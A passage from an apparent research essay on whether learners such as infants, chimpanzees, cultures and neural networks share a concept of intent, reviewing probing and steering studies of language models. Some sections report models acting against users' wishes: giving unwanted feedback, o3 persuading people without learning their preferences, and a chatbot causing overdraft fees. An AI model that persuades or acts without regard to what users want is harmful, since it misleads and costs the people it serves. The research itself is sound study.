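These models make different predictions, unlike the five accounts of the man on the stairs, so her next decision could distinguish between them. But she has never faced an undercharge, so she may have no settled view, and her answer may depend on whether the agent mentions the shop's losses or the customers' savings.

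## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts in practice?

Two observers with the same records of the engineer could choose different models of her. They might still choose the same one if learners tend to sort behaviour in similar ways, and experiments can test whether they do. Psychologists have tested how infants, apes, dogs and people from very different societies understand intent. Computer scientists have compared neural networks, but mostly on pictures and captions, which have little to do with intent.

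### What infants see in a reaching hand

Six-month-olds can't say what they think a person is trying to do, so researchers measure how long they look at events. Infants lose interest in an event that keeps repeating, which psychologists call habituation, and usually look longer again when they notice a change.

*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two objects until their looking time fell to a set level. The experimenter then swapped the objects. In some trials the hand now took a new path to the same object, and in others it took the familiar path to the other object. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other object, so they had apparently registered which object the hand was reaching for, and not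 just how it moved.

Infants did not respond this way when an inanimate object made the movement, or when a person made an unfamiliar one. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and pick up objects on their own, looked equally long at both events.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, with colleagues, tested whether infants expect an agent to take a sensible route to its goal. Infants watched an agent detour around a barrier, which the researchers then removed. The infants looked longer when the agent still made the detour than when it went straight to its goal, even though the detour was familiar and the direct route was new. The result held when the agent was only a shape on a screen. Infants seem to assume, at least roughly, that agents pursue their goals, which is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argue can't come from behaviour alone. Infants make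 this assumption before they can talk, so they can't have learned it from explanations.

Gergely and Csibra themselves suggested that infants in such studies may identify a goal from the visible result of an action, without supposing that anyone had that result in mind. Looking time also has limits as a measure. Some researchers have found that infants in Woodward's set-up also look ahead to the object that the hand will reach for, but *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* reports that looking time and predictive gaze can give different results. An infant who notices afterwards that something was odd may not have predicted anything beforehand.

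### Unwilling or unable

If someone wants to open a box and opens it, the intention and the result match. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, points out that an observer who responds appropriately may therefore be responding only to the result. To separate the two, researchers compare failures that have the same outcome but different intentions.

In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had a woman hand toys to infants. Sometimes the infant got no toy, either because the woman was unwilling (she teased the child with it or played with it herself) or because she was unable (she dropped it by accident). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reacted more impatiently when she was unwilling, for example by reaching or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no evidence of telling the two apart, although infants of that age pass Woodward's test. Recognizing what someone is reaching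 for and telling a refusal from an accident may therefore be separate abilities, so a learner could have one without the other.

In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues gave chimpanzees a similar test. A person repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a glass panel, and then on some trials did not. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains how the researchers matched the trials. The unwilling person stared at the food, ate it, or teased the chimpanzee with it. For each of these behaviours, the researchers devised two versions in which the person was unable to pass the food, but the movement of the food and the person's gaze were nearly the same. One counterpart to teasing was a clumsy person who dropped the food on its way to the chimpanzee. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when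 the person was unwilling. Because the trials were matched, the chimpanzees are unlikely to have done this just by following the food or the person's gaze.

Other tests on apes have given mixed results. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of Tonkean macaques, describes a test in which an experimenter deliberately placed a marker on one box and accidentally dropped it on another. Two- and three-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans all chose the deliberately marked box more often, but another team using a similar method found no such preference in chimpanzees. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, adapted the unwilling-or-unable test for dogs and reported that dogs react differently to someone who is unwilling than to someone who is unable.

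These experiments give the best evidence that a learner can come to track goals without language, since neither nine-month-olds nor chimpanzees learned about goals by reading. But these animals and infants are a narrow sample of possible learners. Infants have human brains, chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, and people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years. All of them also depend on others for food or company, which gives them a strong reason to predict what others will do. The distinction they draw is also coarse. A chimpanzee can tell teasing from clumsiness without distinguishing what a person meant from what would please them, which an AI assistant would often have to do.

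### When a side effect counts as intentional

Adults have a much richer concept of intent, but it has an odd feature. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Joshua Knobe, 2003) describes a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. He foresees that it will have some other effect, which he doesn't care about at all. If we distinguish intended effects from side effects, it seems he doesn't bring about that other effect intentionally, whatever it is.

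To see whether people agree, Knobe gave them one of two versions of the story. A vice-president tells the chairman that the programme will also harm the environment in one version, and that it will also help the environment in the other. The chairman answers both times that he only wants as much profit as possible, and the prediction comes true. Of those who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

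The result has held up well. *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions* reports typical figures of roughly 80 and 20 percent, although these come from Western, educated and rich populations. *The Dual Process model* (2025) describes the effect as highly robust across scenarios and age groups.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the Knobe effect. The review *The Knobe Effect* sorts explanations by whether they refer to our concept of intentional action. If they do, moral judgement may be part of the concept; otherwise, the concept may be morally neutral and something else may distort people's answers. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accepted Knobe's findings about how people talk but doubted that they reveal the concept. "He didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so people who blame the chairman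 may avoid saying it. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues from behavioural and brain data that there is no single cause. It proposes that emotion leads people to call bad effects intentional, while ideas about what is statistically normal lead them to deny that good effects are.

In both versions of the story, the chairman's stated aim is to make money, and a reader has no reason to think this aim changes when "harm" becomes "help". Readers differ over which foreseen results count as intentional. So the core of the concept, what someone is trying to do, looks stable, while its boundary varies with the reader's moral views. An AI with different moral views, or none, could agree with us about everyone's aims and still disagree about which foreseen results are intentional.

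The engineer's slower checkout page is a borderline case of this kind. Suppose she tells the agent that she doesn't care whether customers have to wait. Colleagues who think the delay is unfair to customers with poor connections may say that she slowed the page down intentionally, while colleagues who think it harmless may not. If an agent learned "intentional" from such remarks, the concept would help it predict blame but would be a poor guide to whether she would welcome a repair without the delay. A designer would do better to point the agent at "what she is trying to achieve", though the two phrases sound almost interchangeable.

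### Does intent matter as much everywhere?

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small traditional societies that live by hunting and gathering, herding or growing crops. The other two, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa, were Western. Everyone heard short stories about a man who hits someone, poisons a village well, takes another person's bag or breaks a food taboo. In some stories he acted on purpose, and in others by accident. Other stories left out his intention but included either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

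The researchers pooled the deliberate acts with the motivated ones because the two had similar effects. Across all ten societies, these acts had five times the odds of a rating one point harsher. By offence, intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

The effect of intent also varied by society. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Yet people in every society, including Yasawa, judged a man far less harshly for hitting someone if he did it in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Barrett and colleagues concluded that reasons for acting play some part in moral judgement in every society they studied, though their role differs between societies.

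People may recognise an intention and still think it irrelevant to what the wrongdoer owes. Drivers in Los Angeles pay speeding fines whether or not they meant to speed. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, report a similar pattern in a search of historical descriptions of 146 societies. Of the 38 for which the researchers found relevant information, 16 had rules, typically about killing, that imposed the same penalty whether or not the harm was deliberate. Barrett and Saxe argue that people in every society consider reasons in some contexts and ignore them in others.

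The claim that some societies pay less attention to minds could mean three things. People there might not bother to consider others' thoughts, might think it improper, or might be unable to because nobody taught them how. Only an inability would count against the idea that people everywhere share a concept of intent, and the evidence for such an inability is poor. One experiment compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans. The Yasawa islanders judged accidental harm more harshly than the others did. But when the experimenters first drew attention to the character's thoughts, the islanders' judgements shifted more than anyone else's, so they could evidently take thoughts into account.

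Madagascar is a similar case. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple didn't know they were related. But they do consider intention when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket. A person who did it by accident owes an apology and a replacement, while a person who did it on purpose has to face a village assembly.

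Barrett and Saxe point out that in the 2016 data, societies differed about twice as much in how harshly they judged each offence as in how much weight they gave to intent. This is weak evidence about intent, because a society can treat theft as unusually serious whether or not it excuses honest mistakes. Their argument is better supported by the finding that the weight of intent varied about as much between offences as between societies.

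The differences could still affect an AI that learns from text. On some Pacific islands, people hold that others' thoughts are unknowable or that nobody should guess at them. Among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, speakers in legal disputes almost never attribute a specific thought to anyone. A model trained only on transcripts of these disputes would learn from fewer explicit statements about intent than one trained on American novels, even if the Ku Waru read intentions as well as anyone.

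### Grasping a concept from a few examples

In the discussion below *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth proposed a quick way to guess whether something is a natural abstraction. He checked whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thought human values obviously pass. Evolutionary fitness does less well, because people usually get it wrong until someone gives them the definition.

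Ordinary intent does well by this test. Children correctly use the idea of "what she was trying to do" without being given a definition, and long before they could define it themselves. "What she would want after informed reflection" does much worse because it leaves so many choices open.

However, people can be confident that they share a concept even when nothing in the world fits it. One commenter gave the example of a fair voting system. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions, yet people feel they understand the description of a system that meets them all. "What the committee wanted" may be another such concept, since the three managers' votes formed a cycle. The test also uses people as both teachers and learners, so it can show that a concept comes easily to human minds, but human minds have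 much in common that an AI may lack.

Another commenter predicted that if two networks were trained on different data, the parts that represent "tree" would often give different answers on borderline cases, such as logs, saplings and sparkly plastic Christmas trees. This would match what Knobe found in people, who agree about the chairman's aim but disagree about its side effects. A few examples determine the centre of a concept much better than its edge, and an operator's unusual requests are likely to fall near the edge.

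### Measuring whether two networks agree

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input. As part of their evidence, they found that the more capable a language model was, the more its activations for a set of captions resembled a vision model's activations for the matching pictures. Several 2026 papers have since shown that this result depends on how resemblance is measured.

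Researchers compare how each network arranges the same inputs relative to each other, because they can't compare the activations directly. One network may use 1,000 numbers for each input and another 4,000, and there is no reason to expect the fifth number in one to correspond to the fifth in the other.

One common measure is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each picture, the researchers list the k pictures whose activations are closest to it in the vision model. For its caption, they list the k closest captions in the language model. The score is the average share of the two lists that match:

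overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k

If each list has ten entries and three match on average, the score is 0.3. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are.

Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of inputs at once. For each network, the researchers build a table, K, that records how similar each input is to every other, adjusted so that the average input counts as zero. They then compare the tables:

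CKA = ⟨K<sub>A</sub>, K<sub>B</sub>⟩ / (‖K<sub>A</sub>‖ × ‖K<sub>B</sub>‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. Dividing by the overall size of each table makes the score run from 0 to 1, much like a correlation.

### Why big networks look alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that using larger networks can raise these scores even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. When a layer has many more activations than there are test inputs, the activation vectors for unrelated inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular. The similarity table then consists mainly of each input's similarity to itself, so it looks much the same for any network.

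For two sets of random numbers, CKA is about d / (n + d), where d is the width of both networks and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, random networks 192 activations wide would score about 0.16, while random networks 8,192 wide would score about 0.89. Real activations are less random, so width still inflates their CKA, but usually by less. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem. Two unrelated networks share about k / (n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, however wide they are, which is about 1 percent for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

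The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 32 layers give 384 pairs, while networks with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920, so the deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They match each picture with a random caption, repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers, and record the score. After many shuffles they know what score chance alone can produce. They set a threshold, τ, that chance scores exceed no more than 5 percent of the time, and rescale the real score, s:

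calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes a calibrated score of 0.20. On unrelated random data, the raw scores rose with size while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, and they saw no systematic increase in the calibrated score with model size. The correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, which means that overlap still rose steadily with capability, not that the models shared 85 percent of their neighbours. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models about which pictures are near each other, but not about how near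 they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The experiment used language models from 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. A trend that rises with capability might have continued since, but these data can't show whether it did.

### Which agreement survives?

Two later papers dispute what remains after the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two differences between neighbour overlap and CKA. Neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and measures only which ones are related, whereas CKA covers all inputs and also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate scale from strength, the paper uses a measure that covers all the inputs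 but compares only which ones are linked, not how far apart they are. For each model, the inputs are joined into one connected network with the shortest possible total length of links, and the measure is the number of links two models share.

After the same calibration, this overlap remained robust and generally grew with capability. When they also required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links or on the distances to shared neighbours, agreement weakened, and the stricter the requirement, the less agreement grew with capability. They argue that models agree on which items are related, both near and far, but much less on the distances between them.

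Shi, Han and colleagues found in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that this measure is less global than it seems. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared. So the measure mostly repeats a neighbour test with k set to one.

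Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' main finding. Calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the score that chance can produce also rises with the complexity of the activations. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

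Their paper also reinterprets a result from Koepke and colleagues, who found that neighbour overlap collapses when the number of test inputs grows but k stays the same. With 100 times as many pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much more like it, so models must agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ones. When k grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stays roughly stable. Models that agree on broad groupings can therefore disagree about fine ones. If the same holds for requests, models could agree that two messages are complaints about price but disagree on whether each customer wanted a refund or an apology.

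### Shared neighbours, different concepts

None of these experiments tested intent, and neighbour overlap would be a poor way to test it. For example, a test set might contain four messages, two about discount codes and two about a late delivery. In each pair, one writer wants the problem fixed and the other only wants something to show a manager. Most networks would place the messages in each pair next to each other because they share a subject. With k set to one, any two such networks would have 100 percent overlap, whether or not either of them represents what the writers want.

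Comparing neighbours could also miss a concept that two networks share. One network might group messages by subject and the other by tone, so that they share few neighbours. Both could still contain a direction in their activations that separates people who want a fix from people who want a report. That direction might be too faint to change which messages are closest, but strong enough for later layers to use. A researcher looking for intent would therefore need a linear probe trained on that distinction.

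In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026), Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy come closer to comparing concepts. They propose that networks agree because they all encode which attributes each object has, with each attribute as a direction in the activations. A lemon's activations would combine the directions for "yellow", "sour" and so on. To extract the attributes, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Vision and language models often agreed more on these features than on the original activations.

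This would explain why neighbourhoods are similar across networks while distances aren't. Inputs with many attributes in common end up close together in any good network, but networks can give the same attribute different weights. It also supports natural abstractions more than neighbour overlap alone does, since the features are much closer to what people mean by concepts. But a feature like "yellow" describes the lemon itself, whereas an intention is about an outcome that may never happen, and a picture of a lemon doesn't show anyone's intention. Bangachev and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what representations are converging to.

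### Learners with the same textbook

Large language models train on heavily overlapping text, and later models also train on text generated by earlier ones. If they represent intent in similar ways, the shared text may be the reason, so the similarity is weaker evidence that intent is a natural abstraction than it would be if the models had learned from independent data. Gröger and colleagues note that previous work attributes convergence partly to shared training data, along with scale and similar training goals.

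Comparisons between vision and language models avoid some of this, since images aren't text, but many vision models have also learned from words. Of the five families of vision models that Gröger and colleagues used, CLIP learns by matching images to captions, and another learns from category labels that people assigned. Only two of the base families, MAE and DINOv2, train on images without labels or captions, and even those images come from people, who tend to photograph things they have words for.

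Gröger and colleagues also compared language models with networks trained on video, which can at least show people doing things. Neighbour overlap rose clearly with capability for the larger video networks, but not for the smaller ones. This is the closest their experiments come to Woodward's study of infants watching a reaching hand. However, the developers had further trained these video networks on clips people had labelled with action names. A label such as "opening a bottle" already indicates which parts of the movement matter.

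Models also seem to agree better on more frequent words. Bangachev and colleagues found this pattern when they used common English words to compare language models with models that turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The disagreement behaved like sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a word 100 times rarer would be about ten times noisier. The data fit the natural abstractions view that learners converge on the same facts as evidence accumulates, but they also fit the sceptical view that learners are copying the same habits of speech more accurately.

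The same two readings apply to intent. The sceptic's is hard to rule out for language models, because a model can learn the concept from human writers without having to discover it. On that reading, agreement among ten language models about what the engineer wanted would be closer to one observation than ten. An operator may not mind, since the model would also learn the writers' shared assumptions about people.

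The claim that the structure of the world would lead any capable learner to the concept of intent needs evidence from learners that never read what people say about it. Among those that researchers have tested, infants and chimpanzees come closest to showing the concept. So far, they have shown that they can tell a goal from a movement and a refusal from an accident.

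## Do language models represent what their users want?

Language models can learn about intent from people's own explanations, but it matters whether they have the concept, wherever it came from, because people now ask them to write code and answer customers. Researchers can also read and change a model's activations while it works, which is much harder to do with a chimpanzee's brain activity.

Researchers looked for representations of beliefs in language models before they looked for representations of wants. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues reported that linear probes on a model's activations could predict what a character in a short story believed. Changing those activations also changed how well the model answered questions about the character. Later studies have looked at intentions, but mostly those of characters or of speakers in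 recorded dialogues. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied the intentions of the person messaging the model.

### One birdhouse, two wishes

Someone who tells a chatbot about a birdhouse she has finished may want her work to be noticed, or she may want to know what is wrong with it. Kwon wrote 120 messages of this kind, two for each of 60 objects. In one message of each pair, the sender first says, for example, that she rarely shares her work but is proud of this piece. In the other, she might say that she would rather hear the flaws now than after publishing. Both messages then end with exactly the same words, which in the birdhouse pair present the birdhouse and say that it works.

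Kwon trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, taken after it had processed the whole message and just before it replied. The two messages end identically, so any difference between their activations at that point must come from their openings.

A probe could still succeed by picking up individual words, since "blunt" and "flaws" reveal the answer. To prevent this, Kwon wrote eight pairs of openings, trained the probe on seven, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until each pair had been held out. A classifier that only counted words got 48 percent of the held-out messages right, which is about chance. The probe got 74 percent right at layer 6 of the model's 36 layers, 94 percent at layer 18 and 100 percent at layer 24. When Kwon shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, the probe scored at most 61 percent at these layers.

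In a deliberately flawed version of the test, where the wording gave the answer away, the probe already scored 100 percent at layer 6. In the proper version, the probe needed later layers to reach its highest accuracy, which suggests that the model was working out something the words did not supply directly.

The probe also scored 100 percent on five other open models, so the result covers four model families and models with up to 14 billion parameters. It scored 99 percent on a seventh model with 32 billion. Kwon then tested whether the models had learned the distinction while being trained as assistants. Accuracy was also 99 percent on versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had only been pretrained, as the argument from prediction, and Andreas's version of it, would lead us to expect. However, pretraining may have included some examples of assistants serving users, because recent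 web text contains some conversations with chatbots.

A linear probe also needs very little computation. For this pair of wishes, at least, the translation that worried Wentworth's critics is cheap.

Different models may store the distinction in related ways. Kwon fitted a linear map from Qwen-3B's activations to Llama-8B's and used it to translate Qwen's intent direction into Llama's activation space. The translated direction was close to Llama's own intent direction (a cosine of 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). But the map reproduced the rest of Llama's activations badly, so Kwon treats this result as exploratory.

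### Wishes that nobody states

In the messages described so far, the sender more or less says what she wants, so a model that only kept track of "she asked for criticism" would pass these tests. Kwon tried to rule this out by having both groups of senders make an explicit request, one to celebrate with them and the other to be blunt. The probe was still at least 89 percent accurate at every depth tested in four models, compared with 69 percent for counting words. This shows that the probe detects more than the presence of a request, but the senders still state what they want.

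In the more interesting messages, the sender never states a wish. The birdhouse is a birthday present for the sender's mother, or it is going into a portfolio. Most readers would guess that the first sender wants appreciation and the second wants scrutiny. The probe got 87 to 95 percent of these messages right across the six models, and 93 percent on the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 65 percent from counting words. A probe trained only on messages with stated wishes also correctly sorted all 23 messages that Kwon wrote without a template, such as one from a person who had just run a first five kilometres.

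Birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. Kwon therefore wrote both warm and neutral messages from people who wanted recognition, and both kinds from people who wanted evaluation. A probe trained on the warm messages sorted the neutral ones by intent with 83 percent accuracy in Qwen-3B but only 63 percent in Llama-8B. Probes trained on the neutral messages sorted the warm ones with 75 to 80 percent accuracy. The directions for intent and warmth were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.16.

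So warmth can't be the whole explanation. But 63 percent is not far above chance, which is hard to reconcile with Llama having one stable direction for this wish. Kwon accepts that the direction shifts with context.

The probe could also often tell whether someone describing a difficulty wanted to be heard or wanted it solved, when only the context showed which. It was right 71 to 86 percent of the time across the six models, compared with 57 percent for a baseline using word counts. These scores are lower than those for stated wishes, and most real instructions leave a good deal unstated.

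### Knowing the wish and acting on it

Kwon next tested whether the models' replies reflected this information. A reply counted as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback, criticism or help. Qwen-3B did this for only 65 percent of the senders who wanted recognition. It offered the others feedback, although the probe identified their wish from the model's activations without error.

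Kwon scored the replies with a list of phrases that offer feedback. As a check, Kwon and two other people rated 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them. They agreed well with one another, and the phrase list matched their majority rating on 88 percent of the replies.

Kwon steered the replies by changing the activations at layer 30, adding a direction that separates the two wishes. This raised the share of replies that honoured the wish for recognition to 98 percent. The table gives the results of the same test on all six models.

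| Model | Honours the wish by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models show a clear gap between representing the wish and acting on it. The other three mostly honoured it already, so steering had little room to improve them. Size explains only part of this, since Mistral-7B did better than Qwen-14B, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen honoured the wish only 78 percent of the time. Kwon says some of the difference may come from how eager each model is to give feedback, and declines to draw a trend from so few models.

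Kwon also asked where in the network the gap arises. In Qwen-3B, the wish can be decoded perfectly with the probe at layer 24, but steering there hardly helps (67 percent), while steering at layer 28 reaches 100 percent. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the wish several layers before using it. That may be right, but Kwon admits that the same pattern may hold for features that models do act on, and did not test one for comparison.

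A commercial developer could get nearly the same benefit by stating the sender's wish in the prompt. Telling Qwen-3B what the sender wanted raised the figure to 93 percent. A vaguer instruction, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered it to 45 percent. The model seems to have taken this as a reason to offer more help.

### What the steering does and doesn't establish

Steering is the strongest evidence that the direction Kwon found affects behaviour, but it has weaknesses. Steering along the obvious direction, the difference between the average activations for the two wishes, failed at layer 24. Kwon had to use the probe's weights instead, at a later layer found by searching, and did not test which change mattered. Kwon used separate sets of objects to choose the layer and to test it in only two models, and the effect held up in both.

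Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might also change its replies, so Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random ones of the same strength. In Qwen-3B, steering towards evaluation led to feedback in 17 of 24 replies, compared with 3 when steering towards recognition, a difference of 14. The best random direction produced a difference of 13. In Qwen-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16 and the best random one 15, and in both models most of the random directions did much worse. For the contrast between being heard and getting a solution, random directions did as well as the learned one, which Kwon reports as a failure.

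Among people who had asked for blunt criticism, the same steering towards recognition reduced the share who got the feedback they wanted from 77 to 7 percent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 percent in the other, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama-8B. So steering makes the model treat everyone as if they wanted recognition, rather than making it more responsive to what each person wants. The 98 percent figure comes from a test in which every sender wanted what the steering pushed towards, so a crude push would score well there whatever the model represented about the sender.

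The study also has narrower limits. Its single author wrote the messages. The models are small by present standards, and frontier models might behave quite differently. In Qwen-3B, the effect of steering faded in longer replies as the model drifted back to offering advice. Kwon also stresses that honouring the wish isn't always best, since a kind friend may offer a gentle suggestion to someone who only wanted praise.

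*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a similar gap in negotiation. In its example, a model correctly answers that its partner in a bargaining game wants firewood, but then offers water. It makes a sensible offer only when the prompt tells it to consider the partner's state of mind.

They copied the activations from one layer of a model into a second copy of the model to find where such information sits, then asked the second copy what the negotiators believed, wanted and intended. It answered best with activations from the early layers, which looks like the opposite of Kwon's result. Its answers about intentions were right at most 21 percent of the time in the negotiations, whichever layer was used, but up to 91 percent of the time for the person being persuaded in a set of persuasion dialogues. The two studies may still be compatible, because the earliest layers contain little more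 than the words of the dialogue, so the second copy could have read the dialogue and drawn its own conclusions. The linear probe Kwon used is too simple to do that, so it is a better guide to what a model has already worked out.

### Does the skill survive a new story?

Most research on whether models track other minds has looked only at the models' answers. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others "theory of mind", and the classic test is a story in which Sally puts a toy on the bed and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne hides it under the bed. Children under about four and a half tend to say Sally will look under the bed, because they themselves know the toy is there.

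In 2023, language models began to pass tests like this one. Within weeks, the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. Children's tests are also widely available online, so a model could pass because the story was in its training data.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates stories in which characters move between rooms and see one another only when they are in the same room. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 answered every question correctly when the story matched the classic one. On random stories of the same length, with the same kind of question, GPT-4 got 75 percent right and R1 got 87 percent. Twelve students who tried longer versions averaged 96 percent.

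A 2026 version of the paper adds newer models. On stories of 100 events, every model was better at saying where a character had gone than where one character thought another believed she was, even though the two questions had the same answer. GPT-5.4 scored only nine points higher than GPT-4 on the question about beliefs. Of four kinds of task, all the models did worst on the one that required reasoning about characters' goals.

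Some of the errors had little to do with reasoning about minds. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked the information, and R1 sometimes ran out of room while trying to reconstruct the story. These results don't show that the models lack a concept of belief or intent, but they do show that success on a familiar story is weak evidence of having one. The same applies to Kwon's stories, because the internet is full of people who are proud of what they made and people asking for blunt criticism. A probe that works on those stories might do worse on a wish that people rarely write about.

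### Anticipating an opponent

Tests in which a model has to act on its guesses are harder to pass from memory. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play simple games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds and took into account what the player expected it to do.

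GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1 earned about a third less and shirked in nearly every round. GPT-4.1 matched people once the researchers made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. This resembles the gap in Kwon's study, since GPT-4.1 could do the reasoning but didn't by default. But better scores don't always come from better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned over 50% more when it had to predict first, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

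The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with meaningless letters in place of the names. Opponents varied in how many steps ahead they reasoned about the player. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. When opponents reasoned more steps ahead, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse.

So at least one model could outdo people at anticipating another player. That takes some representation of the other player, but not much of a concept of intent, because everyone in these games wants to score points and the rules set out how. An assistant, by contrast, usually has to work out what the user wants.

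### Persuading people without finding out what they want

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knew some of the facts about the proposals and cared about some of their effects more than others. In most games, revealing two particular facts would win the target over, while revealing everything would lead it to choose another proposal. The persuader therefore had to learn what the target knew and valued, then choose what to reveal.

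The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal that best fitted its values. OpenAI's model o3 played about 200 games in each of two conditions. When it could see what the target knew and wanted, it succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for people. When it had to find this out, it succeeded 6 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people. Disclosing information at random would succeed up to about 10 percent of the time.

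In the harder condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the target's knowledge or wishes and revealed 2.5 facts, while the model asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. The model could evidently use a description of someone's wants, but it didn't carefully find out what the target wanted before acting.

The researchers then replaced the program with people. When the targets played a role with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51 percent of them without seeing those values, and human persuaders managed 34 percent. When targets acted on their own opinions, o3 persuaded 43 percent and humans 37 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but o3 had caught up with the human persuaders. It still mostly supplied facts and hardly asked any questions (0.4 per game in the first case and 0.6 in the second). People may have made this easier by volunteering what they cared about, which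 the program never did.

The researchers conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what they believe and want. They also say that o3's failure against the program could come from weak planning or poor record-keeping. o3 is also now an old model. Users' satisfaction with an assistant is therefore poor evidence that it knows what they want. An agent could win the engineer over in the same way, by giving many plausible facts about its repair without asking about the discount codes.

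### Goals missing from the request

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models could identify goals that users had left out. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, assuming it will schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot instead pays at once from a nearly empty account, which triggers overdraft fees.

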